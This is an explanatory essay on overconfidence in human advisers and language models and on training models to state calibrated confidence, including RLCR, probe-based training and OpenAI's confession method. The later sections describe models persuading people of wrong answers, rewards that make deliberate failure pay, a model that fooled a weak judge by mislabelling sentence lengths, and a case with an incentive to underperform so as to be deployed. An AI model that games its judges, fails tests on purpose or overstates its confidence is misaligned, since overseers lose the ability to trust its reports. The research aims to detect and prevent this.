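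Overconfidence can also spread. Cheng, Anderson and colleagues found in *The Social Transmission of Overconfidence* that people randomly assigned to work in pairs converged on similar levels of overconfidence about their rank. An analyst who returns from a course to an overconfident office may therefore lose some of the benefit without deciding to exaggerate.

Advisers who sell their advice have a more direct incentive to sound confident, which Joseph Radzevick and Don Moore studied in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (2011). A 2009 New Scientist report, reposted by Crossing Wall Street as *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, describes an experiment by Moore in which volunteers earned money by guessing people's weights from photographs. In each of eight rounds, they bought advice from one of four other volunteers. Buyers could see how sure each adviser was, but not which weight the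 adviser favoured. The psychologist Dan Ariely gives the example of an adviser who puts 70% on the range from 170 to 179 pounds and spreads the rest over other ranges.

The more confident advisers sold more from the start, and the advice became more precise over the rounds. Buyers began to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence outweighed this. The increase in precision disappeared when buyers could only accept or decline a single adviser's advice. Radzevick and Moore found that advisers were overconfident even without rivals, and that this helped them sell, but competition increased their overconfidence.

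### Listeners who don't check

Exaggeration benefits speakers less when listeners can check it. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) asked 377 people, mostly students, to guess weights from five photographs with the help of a fictional adviser. The adviser was either very confident (about 95% on average) or not (about 30%), and either always right or always wrong. After each photograph, one group learned how accurate the advice had been, a second group did not, and a third could buy the information for one lottery ticket. Participants could earn at most two tickets per photograph.

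The table shows how far people moved from their own first estimate towards the advice, where 1 means all the way.

| Information about the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

When information about the adviser's accuracy was free, the adviser's confidence made no significant difference. People moved 0.82 of the way towards accurate advisers' advice and 0.53 towards inaccurate advisers' advice. Without that information, they could judge advisers only by their confidence. They rated the confident adviser's credibility only slightly higher (3.5 against 3.2 out of 5) but followed the advice much more closely, so people may not realise how much an adviser's confidence influences them.

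People who had to pay for the information bought it only 22% of the time. Of those with an unconfident adviser, 53% bought it at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. Overconfident advisers therefore benefit both because people follow them more and because people check them less. The price was high, so declining to buy may have been sensible, but both groups faced the same price, so it can't explain the difference between them.

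Trusting a confident stranger is reasonable, since confident people are often more accurate. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argue that listeners take a speaker's confidence as a sign of accuracy until they get evidence about how well the two match.

### When errors come to light

Such evidence can make a confident speaker less credible to listeners. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues had people judge witnesses to a car accident. According to The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, people at first found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had made a mistake about something they had done earlier that day, they found the unconfident witness more credible.

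Other researchers found that overconfident people kept their status after others learned how badly they had performed. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, suspected that the findings differed because people had expressed their confidence in different ways. They asked 444 people to choose between a confident and a cautious partner for a paid task, guessing emotions from photographs of faces. Half read the candidates' statements about how well they had done in a practice round. The other half watched videos in which the candidates talked only about their backgrounds, with the confident one sprawling and speaking firmly and the cautious one hunched and timid.

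About 68% of the readers and 69% of the viewers chose the confident candidate. Everyone then learned that both candidates had scored below average. The confident candidate's share fell to 40% among the readers but was still 67% among the viewers. The pattern held in two repeats, one with a harder task and one with female candidates.

Tenney and colleagues' explanation is that nobody can link a posture or a tone of voice to a claim that turned out false. But viewers did penalise a confident manner when it clearly referred to the candidate's performance. An employer who wants to penalise exaggeration should therefore ask for a probability, record it, and give no credit for an assured tone.

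### Whether people dislike uncertain advice

Advisers may worry too much about admitting doubt. In 2018 Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons reported 11 studies with 4,806 people in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*. People preferred confident advisers to ones who said they were "not sure". But they didn't rate advisers lower for giving a range or a numerical probability, or for saying one result was more likely than another. People did dislike hearing a confident-sounding adviser add "probably", according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) later found that people may be more likely to follow an estimate if it comes with a confidence interval.

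This helps people who have learned to state precise probabilities, but they still have an incentive to inflate them. The advisers in Sah and colleagues' experiment all gave numerical probabilities, and people who couldn't check them still followed the 95% adviser much more closely than the 30% one. When nobody checks, an honest adviser who says 70% can lose the client to a rival who believes 70% and says 95%.

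*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that people who do well on a test of reflective thinking tend to take high confidence as a sign of incompetence, unless the situation seems to justify it. Advisers could also look more expert by lowering their average confidence and varying it more from one prediction to the next. This effect rewards something close to discrimination, though advisers could vary their confidence without knowing anything.

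### Analysts who say less than they know

An audience can also make people underconfident. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, compared 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports with what happened. The analysts were good at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't, but they expressed more doubt than their record justified. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* extended the work to 3,622 forecasts. The researchers could convert 2,013 of these from words such as "likely" into numbers, and again found underconfidence.

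In the Canadian magazine *Policy Options*, the researchers noted that the analysts were more underconfident on hard forecasts than on easy ones, the reverse of the usual hard-easy effect. They attributed this to the pressure on analysts to be right, especially about important questions. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, describe this pressure as coming from critics who blame agencies both for missing threats and for raising false alarms.

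Blame of this kind makes cautious numbers attractive. Suppose an analyst thinks a forecast has a probability p of being right, and a wrong forecast hurts her twice as much as the Brier score says it should. Her expected penalty for reporting q is

p(1 − q)² + 2(1 − p)q²,

which is smallest at q = p / (2 − p). If she believes 80%, her best report is 67%. The minister who reads it has less reason to act than the evidence justifies.

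The evidence that blame causes analysts' underconfidence is incomplete, because none of these studies randomly varied how accountable the analysts were. Kelly and Mandel gave analysts a quiz on city populations, which involved little of the accountability pressure of their normal work. The analysts were still underconfident on the true-false questions, though not about the ranges they gave. Caution may have become a habit, or something other than blame may be responsible.

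### How raters can teach a model to sound sure

When developers use human preference ratings to train a language model, the raters are its audience. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, which scores the language model's answers during reinforcement learning. Like Moore's buyers, the raters choose between rivals and often can't easily check which one is right.

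Tone affects how raters judge answers. In 2023 Tom Hosking and colleagues varied how assertive models' answers were and found that raters underestimated the number of factual errors in the assertive ones. In 2024 Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues examined preference data used to train models and found that raters were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty.

A mild bias in the raters can become a strong one in the model. Reward models usually assume that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

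1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the rewards. If raters choose the more assured of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time, its reward is higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405. Reinforcement learning then makes that answer more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In theory, if the penalty has a weight of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the assured answer by e^(0.405 / 0.1), or about 58. A model that began by sounding assured half the time would end up doing so 98% of the time. Real training may stop well short of this, but nothing in it stops at the raters' 60%.

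In 2024, Jixuan Leng and colleagues attached confidence scores to answers and tested how existing reward models rated them. The reward models favoured answers with high confidence scores, regardless of how good the answers were. This bias corresponds to a positive b in the analyst's incentives, so training against these reward models would teach a model to overstate its confidence.

In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4's calibration error on multiple-choice questions rose from 0.007 after it had learned to predict text to 0.074 after further training, which included reinforcement learning from human preferences. This result is often cited as evidence of the damage, but it describes the probabilities the model gave to the answer options, not the confidence it stated. Reinforcement learning can also make those probabilities more extreme without any preference for a confident tone, by concentrating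 them on the answers with the highest reward. Katherine Tian and colleagues found in the same year that models trained with human feedback often stated confidence that was better calibrated than their token probabilities.

Training on ratings can also make errors harder to spot. In a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, people judged a model's answers under a time limit. Training on human feedback made the model no better at the tasks, but better at convincing people that it was right. The rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24% on reading-comprehension questions and 18% on programming problems. The model's arguments for its wrong answers had become more persuasive, so tone was only part of the problem.

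A model can mislead readers even when it has useful information about its own accuracy. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people language models' answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and their ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' internal probabilities did. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers changed the explanations to express the models' internal confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

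Developers' choices can apparently also make models underconfident, as several Claude models have leaned that way. Training that heavily punishes confident errors could cause this, just as blame may make analysts underconfident, but this explanation is untested.

### Removing the reward for sounding sure

Under the analyst's formula, an employer can reduce exaggeration in two ways. It can give the score more weight, and doubling that weight halves the amount the analyst adds to each report. It can also reduce b, the value of sounding sure. Sah and colleagues' results support showing listeners how past advice turned out, since confidence no longer swayed them significantly once they could see for free how accurate the advice had been. Tetlock and Mellers propose accuracy measures for intelligence agencies, partly so that critics on both sides will trust that nobody has politicised the estimates.

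Listeners should get an adviser's track record without having to ask, because Sah and colleagues' participants usually declined to pay for information about accuracy, and those with confident advisers bought it least. A list of past errors may not be enough, since Moore's buyers avoided advisers who had been wrong but still gave more weight to confidence. Putting the record beside the claim is probably better, as in "patches this agent rated 90% likely to work have worked 75% of the time". The record would have to come from the current version of the model. This recommendation is an inference from the human experiments.

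*Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) gives some support for track records, although it studied biased advice, not overconfidence. In its laboratory experiments, advisers gave little self-serving advice when clients chose between them by reputation. When the researchers introduced disclosure of conflicts of interest, advisers gave self-serving advice that clients found hard to detect. A general warning that a model can make mistakes may likewise be a poor substitute for its track record.

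For models, developers can set b to zero by basing the reward for stated confidence on whether the answer was right, without asking a rater. Leng and colleagues tried a less complete fix, training the reward model to prefer high confidence on answers that raters had chosen and low confidence on those they had rejected. Calibration error fell, and the language models performed about as well as they did with ordinary training. But if a rater chose a wrong answer because it sounded sure, this method still rewards high confidence in it.

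Developers can also separate the confidence from the wording. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) first trained models to attach a numerical confidence to each sentence. They rewarded each model mainly for matching its internal confidence, which they estimated from how consistently it gave the same answer, and to a lesser degree for accuracy and calibration. A second model then rewrote the text with hedges that fitted both the numbers and the intended reader. Developers can therefore change the style for a new audience without retraining the first model.

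Human judges rated the resulting wording on qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness, and preferred it to that of the strongest alternative 96% of the time on average. These ratings don't show whether the judges knew which sentences to trust. A developer who chose the rewriting model by such ratings could reintroduce the raters' bias. To check for this, the developer can repeat Steyvers and colleagues' test on the finished text by asking readers how likely each answer is to be right, then comparing their estimates with the outcomes.

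## Training language models to state calibrated confidence

A model has no reason to sound surer than it is if developers train its stated confidence on outcomes instead of raters' preferences. They usually proceed as follows:

1. Give the model thousands of tasks whose answers a program or another model can check.
2. Have the model write an answer and the probability that the answer is right.
3. Check the answers.
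4. Train the model to narrow the gap between its probabilities and the results.

Developers can train a model to state calibrated confidence in two ways. In supervised training, they train the model to reproduce the confidence it should have stated for each question. They first have to estimate that number, for example from the share of ten attempts that were correct, because a single attempt only succeeds or fails. In reinforcement learning, they score each response with a proper scoring rule, so they don't need to estimate a probability for each question.

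### A reward for being right and knowing it

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) calls its version of the second method RLCR, for "reinforcement learning with calibration rewards". The model reasons about a question, answers it, writes down what might be wrong with the answer, and states a probability q that the answer is right. Its reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between q and that 1 or 0. The table shows the four extreme cases.

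| Answer | Stated confidence | Correctness | Squared error | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right | 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | 100% | 0 | 1 | −1 |

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the model can expect a correctness reward of p. The expected squared error, as worked out earlier for the Brier score, is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The expected reward is therefore

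p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

The expected reward is largest at q = p, where it equals p². If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.49 when the model reports 70% confidence and 0.40 when it reports 100%. Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. With honestly reported confidence, an answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.64, while one with a 30% chance has 0.09. Without the correctness term, the model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

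RLCR teaches a model to give its best guess rather than abstain, because even an answer with a 10% chance of being right has a positive expected reward (0.01) if the model marks it as 10% likely.

Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on two sets of tasks. One had 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one paragraph from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked information it needed. The other had 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. The table compares RLCR with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correct answers.

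| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy: ordinary → RLCR | Calibration error before training | After ordinary training | After RLCR | AUC: ordinary → RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-paragraph questions | New questions of the same kind | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.50 → 0.69 |
| Two-paragraph questions | Six other tests | 53.9% → 56.2% | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.50 → 0.68 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 72.9% → 72.7% | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.47 → 0.67 |
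| Mathematics | Five other tests | 52.5% → 50.9% | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.52 → 0.60 |

On the kind of task the model had trained on, RLCR greatly improved calibration with little loss of accuracy. On other tasks it roughly halved the calibration error compared with ordinary training, but an error of 0.21 or 0.25 is still large, as Damani and colleagues acknowledge.

Much of the gain came from lower confidence. On the two-paragraph questions, the ordinary model's Brier score was 0.37, the same as its error rate, which is what a model would get by reporting 100% every time. The RLCR model scored 0.21. A model with the same accuracy could have scored about 0.235 by reporting 62% on every answer, which is roughly five sixths of the improvement. The rise in AUC from 0.50 to 0.69 shows that the RLCR model had also become somewhat better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

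The reward mattered more than the instruction to think about possible mistakes. Telling the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence only reduced its calibration error from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even when told to skip the analysis.

A developer could also leave the model unchanged and train a second copy to predict which answers are right. On mathematics, such a copy separated right answers from wrong ones better than the RLCR model did (AUC 0.78 against 0.67). The RLCR model did better on unfamiliar tasks (AUC 0.68 against 0.58 after training on the two-paragraph questions), so having the same model answer and judge may have some benefit.

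### Training the confidence separately

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, use a different method to keep the model from raising its score by answering worse. The model first answers a trivia question. The researchers then treat the answer as fixed and train only the confidence, a whole number from 0 to 10. They use the logarithmic score and limit it near 0 and 10 to avoid infinite penalties.

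After training, a small Llama model's calibration error on new trivia questions fell from 0.35 to 0.02 and its AUC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, while its accuracy stayed at 63%. Calibration error also fell on medical exam questions, from 0.45 to 0.11. It didn't improve on common-sense questions (0.28 before, 0.29 after), although AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.64.

The results aren't directly comparable with RLCR's because the models and questions differ, but Damani and colleagues tested a similar method. They took a model that had already been through ordinary training and used the Brier score to train only its analysis and confidence. Calibration error on the two-paragraph questions was 0.08, close to RLCR's 0.03, but AUC was only 0.53. They suggest that ordinary training may have made the model's responses too uniform to learn from, or that learning to answer and learning to judge help each other.

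Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, tried to improve RLCR by having the model state both its confidence in its answer and a probability, r, that its reasoning is sound. The reward falls by a multiple of the squared gap between the two if the answer is right, and by a multiple of r² if it is wrong. They designed this to discourage high confidence in answers that rest on doubtful reasoning. They trained three models on mathematics and also tested them on other subjects.

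| Model | Accuracy on mathematics: ordinary | RLCR | RL-ARC | Calibration error on other subjects: ordinary | RLCR | RL-ARC | AUC on other subjects: RLCR | RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 54.8% | 56.5% | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.6% | 66.0% | 66.1% | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Llama-8B | 59.5% | 52.1% | 56.7% | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

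The Llama result shows that RLCR can reduce accuracy in practice. The mathematics shows only that a model can't raise its expected reward by choosing a worse answer, and training doesn't always find the behaviour with the highest expected reward.

RL-ARC was better calibrated than RLCR on other subjects with all three models, but part of that gain may come from a flaw in its reward. A model can reduce the extra penalties by lowering both of its probabilities, so the reward is no longer a proper scoring rule. If both multiples are 1, a model whose true confidence in its answer is p does best by reporting p / (1 + p(1 − p)), which is 69% when p is 80%. Training with this reward would improve the calibration of any model that remains overconfident on new subjects, whether or not it examined its reasoning. The unchanged AUC of two of the models fits this explanation. Qwen3-8B is better evidence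 for the method, since its AUC rose on other subjects and on mathematics (from 0.76 to 0.83).

### A run in which confidence didn't move

Reinforcement learning doesn't always change a model's stated confidence. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on trivia questions with a reward like RLCR's, using several settings. In the longest run, of 437 training steps, average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. The researchers say they tuned these runs only lightly, so the result shows that calibration wasn't easy to achieve in their setting, but it doesn't show that the method fails.

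A possible reason is that the model's stated confidence varied too little. The training method compares 32 responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all 32 state 92%, every right answer earns 0.99 and every wrong one −0.85, so the model learns only to answer better. A wrong answer with 60% confidence would earn −0.36, but training can't reinforce that response if the model never produces it. This can't prevent every model that has already had further training from changing its confidence, because the Llama model in *Rewarding Doubt* had such training and its confidence did change.

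Xi and colleagues had more success with supervised training. They used a probe, a simple statistical formula that reads a model's internal activity, in this case at the point between its reasoning and its answer. They fitted the probe to predict which answers were right, then used it to correct the model's own examples:

1. The model answered each of 15,000 trivia questions 20 times, stating its confidence each time.
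2. The probe estimated the chance that each answer was right.
3. The researchers replaced the stated confidence with the probe's estimate. In one example, the model had wrongly named York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture, with 85% confidence, and they changed the 85 to 66.
4. Another model rejected examples whose wording no longer fitted the number, such as "definitely true" beside 35%.
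5. The researchers trained an earlier version of the model, from before its post-training, on 10,000 of the corrected examples.

The finished model states its confidence in words and no longer needs the probe. The table compares it with the original model and two alternatives.

| Method | Calibration error: trivia | Three other factual tests | AUC: trivia | Three other factual tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
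| Original model | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.825 | 0.715 |
| Statistical correction of its confidence | 0.013 | 0.274 | 0.825 | 0.714 |
| Training on the share of attempts that were right | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.878 | 0.747 |
| Training on the probe's estimates | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.928 | 0.783 |

When the researchers started instead from the model version used in the reinforcement learning runs, the calibration error on trivia was 0.031, so that version could learn to state calibrated confidence.

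A developer who only needs calibrated confidence on trivia could skip the training, because the statistical correction was slightly better there. But the correction did much worse on the other tests and couldn't improve AUC. Training is worthwhile if the model will face new kinds of questions, or if users need to know which of its answers to check.

The probe's estimates made better training targets than the share of attempts that were right, even though that share was closer to the model's true success rate on each question. Xi and colleagues think the model can learn to report information already present in its internal activity, but can only memorise anything else question by question. Most of the probe's advantage came from questions the model never answered correctly, where training on the probe's estimates taught the model to state lower confidence.

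The probe was much better at identifying which questions the model could answer than which of its answers were right. On trivia, its AUC was 0.95 over all answers, but 0.74 when comparing right and wrong answers to the same question. On the other tests, the same-question AUC was between 0.56 and 0.70.

### What the models learned

A model that learns to predict its own accuracy may have learned where its knowledge ends, or just found a clue that usually predicts whether it is right. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, tried to find out which. They trained ten open models to predict how well they would do on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic before answering them. They tested the models only on question categories left out of the training.

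The correlation between the models' confidence and their accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of training, because the researchers asked the untrained models to state their confidence as a number but measured the trained models' confidence with a probe.

They then compared the trained confidence with two features of each model's answers, accuracy and consistency. Accuracy is the probability the model gives to the correct option. Consistency is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly over the options and 1 if it puts all of it on one option. Suppose a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88 whichever option is correct, but its accuracy is 97% if the option it favors is correct and 1% if it isn't.

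After Qwen3.5-9B was trained on medical questions, its confidence on questions from new medical fields correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It was highly confident on many questions to which it reliably gave the same wrong answer. On arithmetic, its confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The arithmetic test problems were only slightly easier or harder than the training problems, whereas a new medical field such as ophthalmology is a different subject.

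The difference seems to come from how closely the test questions resembled the training questions. The confidence of models trained on arithmetic tracked their accuracy on new arithmetic problems, but tracked their consistency on science and medicine questions. Within the tests, confidence was also closer to consistency when a question was less like the training questions. The models learned to match their confidence to their consistency early in training and to their accuracy later.

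Consistency is a sensible clue to accuracy because a model that knows a subject usually gives the same correct answer each time. Confidence that mostly follows consistency can therefore still correlate highly with accuracy. But the clue fails when a model repeats an error. Yax and colleagues argue that a model may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, in which case nothing inside it distinguishes the two. Similarly, on questions that most people got wrong, Koriat's volunteers were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

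Xi and colleagues' results support this. They asked models each multiple-choice question several times, with the options in different orders. When a model gave the same wrong answer in every order, its average confidence stayed between 0.65 and 0.89, regardless of how the researchers had trained the model or measured its confidence.

Some training methods mainly target consistency. Liu and colleagues combined one such method with a rewriting model. Their method also rewards a model for predicting how consistent it has been. But a perfectly consistent model would still be sure of the errors it repeats.

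Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B each training question several times and measured consistency as how often the most common answer came up. They then checked how often answers with that level of consistency were right, and used that success rate as the target for stated confidence. Using raw consistency as the target instead left AUC about the same but raised calibration error from 0.05 to 0.31 on one test of academic questions, because even very consistent answers were often wrong.

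On school mathematics, GPT-4.1-mini's calibration error fell from 0.75 to 0.04 and its AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.76. The table shows results on subjects outside the training, first after training on single questions only, then after additional training on choosing which of two questions the model was more likely to get right.

| Test | Calibration error: before | Single questions | Both tasks | AUC: before | Single questions | Both tasks |
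|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Medicine | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Law | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Calibration got worse on the test of common misconceptions. We would expect confidence based on consistency to be too high there, because a model that has absorbed a misconception will repeat it. But calibration error doesn't show whether confidence was too high or too low, so this explanation is uncertain.

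Training models to state a probability didn't reliably make them better at choosing between two questions, or the reverse. If training had taught the models a general sense of their own knowledge, training on either task should have helped with both. Training on both tasks improved GPT-4.1-mini's performance on each. It also improved Llama's stated probabilities on new subjects, but Llama became slightly worse at choosing between questions than when it was trained on that task alone. The training that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave people also carried over to only some related tasks.

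### Testing a trained model before relying on it

These experiments mostly used small models and short questions with definite answers. A developer who trains a coding agent this way therefore has to test its calibration on the kind of work the agent does, not just on held-out examples from the training set.

The developer should first test the model on topics left out of training, including some very unlike the training topics. For a coding agent, these might be a new programming language or a much larger codebase. The results for each topic should stay separate, because a good average can include a bad result. A poorly calibrated model can also look good on a single topic. In Damani and colleagues' tests, the ordinary model looked well calibrated on common-sense questions only because it reported 85 to 100% confidence on everything and happened to get about 90% of those questions right.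 Measuring AUC as well would reveal this problem.

The developer can next look for errors that the model repeats, by asking each question ten times with the options reordered or the wording changed and keeping the questions that get the same answer every time. Suppose there are 200 of these and the model is right on 170. Reporting 85% confidence on all of them would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help find the 30 errors. If AUC within this group is close to 0.5, the model's confidence probably reflects little more than consistency. The developer can also check whether the errors share a subject, since a user who asks only about that subject would see only confident mistakes. A coding agent can repeat an error by misreading the same requirement in every attempt, and finding such errors requires tests that somebody else has written.

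The developer should also ask for the same judgement in a second way and see whether the two agree. One option is Steyvers and colleagues' comparison task, with questions such as "Which of these two patches is more likely to pass?" Another check is to add up the model's confidences in answers that can't all be true. If it gives three such answers to a question over several attempts, the total shouldn't exceed 100%. The RLCR model's total was about 100% on the kind of question it had trained on, but higher on other topics. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained a model to list several answers at once with a probability for each, such as 40% for tuberculosis and 30% each for pneumonia and bronchitis. Its lists contained more of the correct diagnoses than repeated single answers did, but its first choice was right less often (43% against 55%).

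A model's reasoning sometimes contains a second report of its confidence. Xi and colleagues tested another method, ConfTuner, which trains only the final number. About a fifth of the trained model's responses also stated a confidence in the reasoning, and in 28% of those the two numbers differed by more than 20 points. In one case the model reasoned that its confidence was "maybe around 60%" and then reported 20%. On factual tests outside the training, the ConfTuner model had a higher AUC than the one trained on the probe's estimates, so a developer who looked only at the final numbers could easily have preferred it.

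## Where training a model differs from training a person

Evidence from training people is a good guide to training models only where the two kinds of training work alike. Some of its lessons depend on facts about people that aren't true of models. For example, people remember yesterday's mistakes, and nobody can read their confidence directly from their brains.

### When the answer and the confidence share a reward

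A weather forecaster can't change the weather to improve her score, but a model chooses the answers it is scored on. Developers often train the answers and the stated confidence with a single reward, so a badly designed reward can make the answers worse.

RLCR, the method of Damani and colleagues, gives 1 point for a right answer and subtracts a Brier penalty. Suppose a developer replaced the Brier penalty with the logarithmic score, which is also a proper scoring rule. A right answer with stated confidence q would then earn 1 + ln q, and a wrong one ln(1 − q). A model with a chance p of being right, which it reports honestly, can expect

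p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

If a model has a 30% chance of answering correctly and reports 30% confidence, its expected reward is 0.30 for correctness minus a log-score penalty of 0.61, or −0.31. The model could instead write an answer it knows is wrong and give it 0% confidence. Its reward would then be 0, with nothing for correctness and no confidence penalty, since ln 1 = 0. Under this reward, failing on purpose scores better than an honest attempt whenever the chance of success is below about 65%. With the Brier score, the honest attempt has an expected reward of 0.3² = 0.09 and deliberate failure still gets 0, so trying is better.

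A bigger reward for right answers reduces the problem. With 3 points instead of 1, a model gains by failing deliberately only when its chance of being right is below about 13%. But no finite reward removes the incentive completely if the penalty for a confident error is unlimited. Damani and colleagues show that the penalty must have a limit and that the reward must be large enough relative to it. For example, if the developer restricts confidence to between 1% and 99%, a reward of more than 4.6 points removes the incentive under the logarithmic score.

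With the Brier score, the reward for a correct answer must be at least 1 point. If a developer cut it to half a point, perhaps to emphasize calibration more, the model would score higher on average by deliberately failing every question where its chance of being right is below 50%.

Damani and colleagues warn that if developers reward only calibration, larger models in particular may learn to give deliberately wrong answers with 0% confidence. This prediction comes from the mathematics, and it might never happen in a real training run, because training can reinforce such an answer only if the model sometimes produces one.

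People also underperform on purpose when it benefits them. Some people who claim compensation for a head injury deliberately fail memory tests. Psychologists catch some of them because they score well below chance on two-choice questions, which is very unlikely unless they know the right answers. Sales staff may hold back in a good year so that their manager doesn't raise next year's target. But the volunteers in calibration experiments had little to gain from failing on purpose. They also often had to pick from a few given options, which makes it harder to be sure of giving a wrong answer than on an open-ended question, where any nonsense answer is wrong.

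If the same reward trains a model's answers and its confidence, the choice of proper scoring rule can determine whether training encourages correct answers. This weakens the lesson that any proper scoring rule will do and that the choice depends only on how much a confident error matters. Developers can avoid the problem by holding the answer fixed while they train the confidence, as *Rewarding Doubt* did.

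### A report rewarded only for honesty

When developers score a model's confidence against outcomes, the model can't raise its score by merely sounding honest. But users also want to know things that no automatic test checks, such as whether an agent ignored an instruction or took a shortcut. Developers then need a judge, usually another model, to score the agent's report, and the agent may learn to write whatever the judge scores highly.

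OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train a model to report honestly on its own answers. After the model answers, another message asks it for a "confession" that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, including implied ones, assesses whether the answer followed each, and notes anything the model was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty and completeness. This score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets more for admitting it.

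OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers trained the confession instead of the task 25% of the time. They then tested the model in 12 evaluations meant to provoke misbehaviour, such as cheating or making up facts. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases.

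That figure is a share of all cases, so it doesn't give the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed. That share would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half the cases, and 22% if it misbehaved in a fifth of them.

In another experiment, the researchers deliberately used a weak judge that was bad at counting. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length, and the judge got worse at spotting its failures. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but the model became more honest in them, and by the end it admitted nearly all of these failures.

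Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that a model can earn more reward by confessing honestly because the truth is easy to tell. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of fooling the judge with a fake solution, so faking earns more than trying. A false confession might also fool the judge half the time, but in an honest one the model can point to the exact line that fakes the result, which is easy to check. Honest confessions therefore earn more than false ones as long as the judge accepts them more than half the time.

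This argument covers only misbehaviour that the model can recognise. Most failed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't noticed. Unnoticed mistakes are the main problem for calibration. An agent that misreads a specification, writes the wrong program and tests it against the same misreading can honestly report that it followed every instruction, so users would still need a probability that the work is right.

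Barak and colleagues mention other limits. A model might confess honestly to what the developer asks about but leave out problems nobody thought to ask about. In many of their tests, a monitoring model did worse with the confession than with the original model's written reasoning. They also found an apparent step backwards on a test that gave the model a reason to fail on purpose, because a score above 50% would stop its developers from deploying it. After a newer round of confession training, the model often admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explicitly say why.

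Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, doubts that the improvement came from greater honesty. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well without the training, and OpenAI's researchers found no deliberate omissions when they examined the untrained model's failures. If the model wasn't lying in its confessions, training couldn't have made it lie less. Marks thinks the training probably made the confessions more thorough rather than more honest, which is still useful.

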